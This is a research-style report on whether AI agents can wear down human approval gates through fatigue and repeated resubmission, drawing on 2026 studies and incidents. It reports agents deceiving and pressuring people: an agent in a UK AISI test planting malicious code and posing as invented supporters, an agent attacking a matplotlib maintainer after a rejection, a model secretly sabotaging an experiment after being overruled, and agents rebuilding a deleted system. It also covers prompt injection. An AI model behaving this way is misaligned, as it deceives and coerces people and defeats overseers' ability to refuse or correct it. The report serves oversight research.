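# Approval fatigue and repeated resubmission: can AI agents wear down human review?

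## What is an approval gate, and how could an agent wear it down?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. Some of these actions can do irreversible damage, so most agent products require permission for the riskier ones. An *approval gate* is the point where a proposed action waits until someone allows or refuses it. The *reviewer* is whoever makes that decision, usually the person who gave the agent its task. Some products now use a second AI model, an *automatic reviewer*, instead of a person.

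Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call the approval prompt the most common safeguard on agents and the main point at which human judgment enters the agents' work. The prompt can fail on a single request that the reviewer misjudges, but it may also fail gradually. A reviewer who has clicked through two hundred requests may no longer read the next one, and an agent can reword a refused request and submit it again minutes later. The question is how much fatigue or resubmission raises the chance that a reviewer approves a dangerous action they would have stopped on a fresh look.

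### One request, from command to click

Most of the published detail concerns coding agents, which write and run software on the user's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a session works. The user opens a project folder and types a task. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction such as "run this command". A surrounding program, called the harness, checks whether the command needs approval. If it does, the agent waits for the user to agree. The harness then runs the command and passes the result back to the model, which issues its next call. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

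The manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows a sample prompt asking the user to approve the command `npm test`, which the prompt describes as "Run the test suite". The user can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to an automatic reviewer; or no. Three of the four approve the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that, for a command like this one, also applies in future sessions on the same project. A "no" without a comment normally ends the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and immediately tries something else.

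The human reviewer sees only some of the agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists the gate as a standard design in which fixed rules block plainly dangerous actions, other rules let low-risk ones through, and a human reviews the rest. How many are left for the human depends on the set-up. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a snapshot of the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval.

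*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use. A command is also a poor guide to its effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, some with confirmed harm and some only exposing a weakness. An uninformative prompt was among the causes in 31 reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. People are more likely to post about failures than about prompts that worked, so these counts help show how gates fail but are weak evidence of how often they do.

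### Volume and persistence

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate, whatever the psychological cause. Because the reviewer pays less attention to every request, a dangerous one can be approved the first time it is submitted, for example as the 140th in a run of otherwise harmless requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. These are self-reports, so people probably review requests less carefully than the figures suggest. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests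 kept coming.

Three narrower terms describe possible mechanisms. *Habituation* means responding less to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore or override alarms when there are many and most are false or unimportant. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it oneself. It doesn't need to build up, so it can affect even the first request of the day.

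An agent uses persistence when it keeps resubmitting a single refused request until it is approved. A *resubmission* is any new request for the refused action, or for the same result by other means. Persistence could succeed even against a reviewer who reads every word, because the new description may omit whatever revealed the problem in the old one, or because a colleague who never saw the refusal may be on duty by then.

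Volume leaves only a long list of ordinary-looking approvals in the records, whereas persistence leaves a refusal followed by an approval of much the same thing, which a program can search for. Two defences depend on that pattern. A *denial limit* is a rule that stops an agent, or hands over to a person, after a set number of refusals. A *reversal audit* is a second, independent check of approvals that followed a refusal of the same or a similar request. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the company's own denial limit as a backstop against an agent "repeatedly pushing towards an outcome the user wouldn't want".

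In practice, volume and persistence will often occur together. Each resubmission gives the reviewer another request to read, and a tired reviewer is less likely to notice that a request repeats an earlier one.

### Reframing and revision

Many resubmissions are harmless, and some are what the reviewer hoped for. The following example, which extends one from Hossain and colleagues, shows how these differ from harmful resubmissions. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and ask to send it. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Suppose the user opens the file anyway, finds the raw rows and refuses.

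The agent might now resubmit the same file with a new explanation, saying that the auditor needs the individual rows to verify the totals. This is *reframing*, a resubmission with a new description or justification but the same effect. Or the agent might rebuild the file with only the totals and ask to send that. This is *revision*, a resubmission in which the agent has changed the action to meet the reviewer's objection. Both requests may look equally reasonable on the screen, so to tell them apart, the reviewer has to compare what would leave the company each time and ignore the agent's explanation.

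This is hard to do at an ordinary gate, where the description appears above the command. Anthropic designed its automatic reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

A refusal is supposed to make the agent revise its approach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual for the automatic reviewer in Codex, an agent whose request is refused is told not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals, and a rule against all resubmission would prevent those solutions.

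Users who refuse a request rarely say how much they are ruling out. The user who refused `report.csv` may have objected to that file, to the auditor seeing any row-level data, or to sending anything before a colleague had checked it. Salerno and colleagues propose that products let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "do not read my password file" is a narrower instruction than "do nothing that requires my password". One of their interviewees had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by some other means. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, but had no way to tell whether it had instead found a legitimate alternative. A changed request should count as a revision only if it meets the user's objection. If the agent strips the suppliers' names from the invoice rows but leaves the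 amounts, it has changed the file without meeting an objection to row-level data.

### Why an agent would keep asking

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent may attempt a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness. The agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials.
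- Honest mistake. The agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy.
- Prompt injection. Someone has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool result, as in the vendor's note above, and they redirect the agent to the attacker's task.
- Misalignment. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

When Anthropic drew up this list, it said it did not see misalignment in practice, but it has since had to qualify that. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that were meant to be simulations. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, saying the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so the behaviour falls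 somewhere between overeagerness and misalignment as the list defines them. No person was approving the models' steps in those runs, so the incidents are evidence about what drives an agent but don't show how a reviewer would have performed.

The right answer is to block the request whatever its cause, but the cause matters more after the refusal. A clear explanation may be enough to correct an honest mistake, but it will do little against planted instructions, because their author can anticipate a refusal and supply the next justification in advance.

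An agent can wear down a reviewer without setting out to do so. Trębacz and colleagues note that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle. An agent that tries a different route whenever a command fails may do the same when a person says no, even if it has no representation of the person's patience. The volume of prompts from ordinary work can also tire a reviewer, and an attacker whose planted instructions take effect late in a long session benefits from that fatigue without having caused it.

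Training might add to the pressure. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve quickly, developers count the approvals as successes, and further training then favours whatever tired reviewers let through, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This could happen without anyone intending it. The loop is a hypothesis based on how such training works, and the paper does not show that any deployed agent has learned to do this.

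### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve prompts without reviewing them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic says that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking. But it also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which careful reviewers would approve too.

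Suppose that 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, while one who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. A careful reviewer who mistakenly refused a few harmless requests in every 100 would lower the approval rate by more than that one-point difference.

Two quantities need separating. The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of all requests that are dangerous. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. If *f* is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses as well, then

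approval rate = *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

When *b* is small, the first term is close to zero, so the approval rate depends very little on *c* and mostly on how often the reviewer turns down harmless requests. For example, Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, which would look like rubber-stamping in a human. But on artificial test cases it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection.

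A high approval rate does show that the reviewer approved dangerous requests if those requests outnumber the refusals. If 10 of 100 requests are dangerous and the reviewer approves 99, the reviewer has caught at most one of the ten. This argument requires knowing how many requests are dangerous, and in everyday use nobody has labelled them.

The catch rate has a loophole of its own, since a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. Hossain and colleagues therefore report it together with the share of legitimate requests that people approve. In their study 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones, which makes a catch rate of 45% and an overall approval rate of 73%. Put the same people, behaving in the same way, in front of a queue where 1 request in 100 is unsafe,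 and their approval rate rises to about 91%. They would still be missing more than half of the dangers. (Whether people do behave the same way when danger is rare is doubtful.)

Whoever runs the gate can't measure the catch rate from live requests alone, because a dangerous request that the reviewer missed looks like every other approval until something breaks. They have to plant requests whose correct answer they already know. A *seeded test* is a harmless dummy request that looks dangerous, placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer refuses it.

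## Do AI agents keep pressing after a refusal?

Some AI agents keep trying after a refusal. In routine work, they mostly issue the same command again, and they do so less when the refusal is explained. A few agents have gone much further, including one that argued with strangers under invented names to get malicious code accepted. The evidence consists of counts of repeated attempts in routine work and a handful of detailed cases involving overeager and misaligned agents. There is very little evidence on how persistent agents are when they are following instructions planted by an attacker.

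### Routine work

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service tasks to five of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models. A program checked every tool call against fixed rules and blocked any call that broke one. One rule required the customer to confirm an exchange before the agent made it. In one version of the experiment, the agent received only a notice that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

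| Model | Blocked calls per refused action, no reason given | Blocked calls per refused action, reason given | Refused actions later put right, no reason given | Refused actions later put right, reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5 of 307 | 5 of 276 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 | 1.4 | 8 of 141 | 13 of 104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.6 | 1.5 | 9 of 56 | 12 of 42 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 9 of 57 | 8 of 46 |
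| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3 of 59 | 10 of 58 |
| All | 1.6 | 1.4 | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

When refusals came without a reason, the agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, or about six repeats for every ten refused actions. When refusals came with a reason, the agents made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, or fewer than four repeats for every ten. Revisions, in which an agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the refused action, rose from 5.5% of refused actions without a reason to 9.1% with one, but remained uncommon.

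Confusion probably caused some of the repetition. An agent that is told only that a call did not run can't distinguish a refusal from a technical fault, and retrying is a sensible response to a fault. But the smallest model repeated itself just as often when it was given an explanation.

The checker was a program, so repeated attempts could not tire or persuade it. The study measures how often an agent tries again, but not how often this would work on a person. The models were also small, and the large ones behind commercial coding agents may behave differently.

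OpenAI's figures for Codex, a stronger agent, are less detailed. Codex continued by a safer route after more than half of refusals overall. In the company's illustrative snapshot, it did so after four of seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors for cases where Codex tries to game the reviewer, and halts a run after repeated refusals to make such attempts less likely. They don't explain how they judged a solution acceptable or give the number of attempts to game the reviewer, so we can't tell from the figures how often this happens.

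An agent might press harder after a refusal when an attacker has redirected it. Sankar and colleagues also tested their checker on such attacks. It reduced the success rate of attacks through instructions in outside data from 22.3% to 3.8%, and of attacks that addressed the agent directly from 57.9% to 5.9%. The checker blocked 24,461 calls during attacks in six fields of work, but this total mixes first attempts with repeats, so it provides little evidence about persistence. Few users would accept a checker as strict as the one in this test, because its rules forbade almost every action that changed anything and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

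### The AI Security Institute incident

The most detailed record of an agent putting pressure on people comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, AISI was giving agents simulated computer networks to break into. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and later found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

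In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 searched the internet and wrongly concluded that a small open-source program on the code-sharing site GitHub would lead it to its target. It hid malicious code in what looked like a bug fix and submitted this as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the program's maintainer approves it. The maintainer had no connection with the test. The agent also emailed developers under invented names to get the change accepted.

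Before the maintainer had decided, a computer science student named Sinan Can Demir noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), the agent replied that its change was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree and press the maintainer to accept it.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the malicious code it had submitted with a new variant. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how it claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. The agent presented this reframing as a revision, so a maintainer who relied on its explanation could have believed that it had dealt with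 the objection.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his conclusion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then refused the change "for security reasons". AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

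The incident shows that a current agent can apply this kind of pressure without being told to, and that the pressure can make a careful person doubt a correct judgement. It is weaker evidence about resubmission, because most of the documented argument came after a bystander objected but before the maintainer refused, while the request was still open. However, AISI reports that the agent considered continuing under a new identity. Elsewhere in the tests, an agent appealed after GitHub suspended its account, which is closer to asking again after a "no".

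The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination the public cannot buy. In some runs the agents received the wrong task description and so believed they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also went beyond the task's intended scope in runs where they had the right description. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and the exercise had no live monitoring. AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

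AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about one in five) contained an unsanctioned action, but most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The 122 runs therefore provide little more than a single case for judging how often agents put pressure on a human reviewer.

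### Would a clear prohibition have stopped it?

AISI's researchers later reran the episode in simulation to see what would have made the agent stop (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious change. Like many long-running agents, it was working from a written summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real.

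With all 16 statements in the summary, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the model was asked separately about the attack, about four of the statements were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts alone, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on refusals, but it still isn't a dependable barrier. With so few runs, the underlying rate of disobedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. A prohibition from the user might carry more weight than one in the agent's own notes, but this experiment did not compare the two.

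Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September. Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. Rates from this setup are weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a routine task such as tidying a spreadsheet.

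The models' reasons for holding back may matter more to a reviewer than the rates. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but an agent that stops only because a technical barrier or a refusal blocks it may continue once it finds another way.

Later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. GPT-6 Astra's high rate may overstate what it would do with real people, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

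### Agents that dispute the decision

In the AISI incident, getting the code accepted was a step towards another goal. In a case from early 2026, the agent focused on the refusal itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on Shambaugh to coerce him into reversing the decision.

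*AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection* (2026), an article on a site that collects AI news, reports that Shambaugh had applied a project policy requiring a human who understands the code to take part in its review. It says the agent researched his record as a contributor, gathered personal information about him from the web, and accused him of insecurity and of "protecting his turf".

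This is a clearer example of pressing after a "no" than the AISI incident, because here the refusal came first. Rewriting the code would not have met Shambaugh's objection, which was that there was no responsible human. Instead, the agent tried to make refusing harder on him personally. Even a fully alert reviewer can give in to that kind of pressure, so measures against fatigue would not help much.

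People have put similar pressure on maintainers. The best-known example is xz Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Several accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. A contributor who had spent more than two years earning his trust gained that control and planted a backdoor, which an engineer discovered in 2024. The accounts played a similar role to the engineer the AISI agent invented, but the aim was larger, since whoever controls a project no longer needs anyone's approval. The AISI agent also needed far less time. The institute's timeline of the whole attack covers 34.5 hours. In the matplotlib case, the agent attacked the reviewer directly, without faking outside support.

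After a refusal, an agent may also act without permission instead of asking again. Lynch and colleagues built a simulated AI company in which an agent had objected twice to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead told it that the decision was final and restricted its right to post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in 8 more it interfered but told the team. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, its colleagues would notice and restart it. Eleven other models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs combined, but they interfered openly more often, in 2 to 13 of 20 runs depending on the model.

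The researchers had searched for situations that provoke misconduct, and 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs contained a remark that the model might be in a test, so its rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The case still shows a limit of the gate, because a reviewer cannot refuse an action that the agent takes secretly instead of requesting again. A denial limit would not detect such an action either.

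In a comparable case outside a simulation, agents undid a decision that people had made. OpenAI researchers described how agents involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face had been using an internal OpenAI system as a message board. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the agents' credentials, and that the agents then rebuilt it by another method. Nobody had put a request to a reviewer, though, and the agents may have mistaken the deletion for a fault.

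### How deliberate was the pressure?

The best evidence of intent to mislead is in the AISI agent's own reasoning. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage in which the agent plans to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it assessed.

It is harder to establish whether the agent thought its readers were real, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. In the follow-up study, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, and it gave many invalid reasons for thinking he was simulated. For example, it treated signs that he used an AI coding assistant as proof that he was an AI himself. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think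 a drive to complete the task probably caused it, though they knew too little about the model's training to confirm that.

The agent's written reasoning is limited evidence, because the passage Willison reproduces is a summary by a smaller model, and models don't always write down what influences them. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the summarising model at one point refused to continue, saying it would not assist with social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive.

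Outside researchers disagree about how much to conclude from the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and warned that talk of rogue AI can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, finds it more worrying that agents from several companies keep choosing routes their operators did not authorise. Mitchell's explanation accounts for much of the AISI incident, since human hackers also deceive people to get access. It fits the matplotlib case less well, because contributing to a charting library does not require attacking anyone.

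None of these agents is known to have sent requests in order to tire a reviewer. The agent in the AISI incident tried to persuade people with a false explanation and an invented supporter, and the matplotlib agent used public criticism. The Qwen models repeated their calls, but to a program rather than a person. A deliberate attempt to tire a reviewer would also be hard to distinguish from the many requests an agent normally makes in a long session.

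## How often do people catch a dangerous request from an agent?

In the largest test so far, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands, while an automatic reviewer refused almost nine in ten of the same commands. In smaller studies with other kinds of request, people caught roughly 40% to 60%. If catch rates in ordinary work are anywhere near this low, a harmful agent will often succeed on its first request, without having to wear anyone down.

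### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, in the article announcing that automatic review would become the default in Claude Code. It had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested its automatic reviewer on the same commands.

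| | Automatic reviewer refused | Automatic reviewer approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human reviewers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic reviewer caught 89.0% of the same commands. They disagreed on 806 commands, and the automatic reviewer refused all but six of these.

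People rarely caught the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that it also refused, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it let through. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the model to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming that people had behaved in the same way. People might check more carefully if a model had already removed most of the requests, but this experiment didn't test that.

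People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents.

The decline within sessions explains only about 36 of the 910 misses, though. If people had kept up the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of the rest must have some other cause, such as habits from earlier work, commands people didn't understand, or having no reason to care what happened in a test environment.

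The decline may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points instead of following the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

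### How far can we trust the result?

The testers were not working on their own projects, which could have made them careless. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Someone who approves a destructive command on a vendor's test machine might well refuse it on a laptop with their own files. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which usually makes people more careful.

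It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces. Approving a command without knowing what it does is a different mistake from approving it because you have stopped reading. Anthropic did not publish the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

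The article also does not give the share of harmless prompts that each reviewer refused during the experiment. But the automatic reviewer probably did not get its result by refusing indiscriminately. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, Anthropic found that this reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The company designed the test and sells the product that won the comparison. A modest bias in the choice of commands or testers would not reverse a split of 800 to 6, but it could easily change the human catch rate. The 13.6% figure is therefore better read as the result for these commands and testers than as a general estimate.

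Anthropic had been more cautious in March 2026, when it conceded that the automatic reviewer was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully before approving it, since it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The August experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, at least under test conditions. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

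The experiment has attracted little detailed criticism. Willison accepts that approving actions every few steps "is clearly not going to result in safe behavior", and notes that the automatic reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He asks for independent confirmation, but mainly of Anthropic's accompanying claims about prompt injection. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with people.

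Anthropic has some supporting evidence from users' own projects, which partly answers the objection about test environments. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks, and the safety systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each.

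### Higher catch rates in smaller studies

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the nearest thing to an independent comparison. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

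The 34 participants whose approval was needed for every action refused 60% of the overreaching ones (142 of 238) and approved 94% of the necessary ones. One overreaching action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many real users might welcome that call, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Without it, the refusal rate for overreaching actions rises to 68%.

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, even though the actions were less obviously dangerous. Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 requests overreached, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had little time to tire, and they had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. Hossain and colleagues also used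 a short series with many unsafe requests, and people with a conventional prompt caught 45% of them. None of these studies tested each difference separately, so they can't show which matters most.

The catch rate can change a lot even when the prompts stay the same, as another group in Yan's study shows. These 35 participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant then asked, they refused only 66 of 199 overreaching actions (33%). This somewhat understates how much they caught, because participants who chose "never" no longer saw the requests they were most likely to refuse. Even counting the automatic blocks, though, the group stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions.

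*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people review finished code rather than requests to act. Each of 36 programmers completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). Those who rated themselves advanced fixed 57%, while self-rated beginners fixed 17%.

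In 34 of the 43 cases where the programmers handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an approval gate works.

Halfway through, the researchers showed the programmers how well their first three solutions had worked. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the pattern may not hold.

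### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than single commands.

That is plausible, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, and the user sees it before the agent does the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things a product can show a reviewer.

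But people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A user may turn down a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most individual commands are routine steps towards something the user has already asked for. The contrast shows that Claude Code users don't accept everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approve.

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026. The rate has risen since then, but the models and the mix of prompts may also have changed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users have become less careful.

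Many requests never reach a person. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so people had no chance to catch dangerous requests in those sessions.

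An Anthropic usage study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have replaced step-by-step approval with a different kind of supervision.

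### Do reviewers become more lenient with experience?

The best long-term data come from people's reviews of code changes that agents propose on GitHub. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten such changes. The researchers ordered the reviews by each reviewer's experience and divided them into ten equal groups. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest.

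These rates look low beside the 97% for permission prompts because a reviewer on GitHub can also leave comments without approving or rejecting. Explicit requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Over the same span, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

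Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers learned from good experiences that the agents deserved more trust.
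- A growing workload pushed reviewers towards approval.
- Reviewers became habituated and inspected the code less closely.

They favour habituation as the explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had gained justified trust would have kept inspecting just as closely. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because comments mostly record problems that a reviewer has found. If the agents' code had improved, a reviewer who read every line would also have approved more and commented less.

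In January 2025, reviewers in these projects approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general, but the same divergence would appear if the agents had improved and the human contributors had not.

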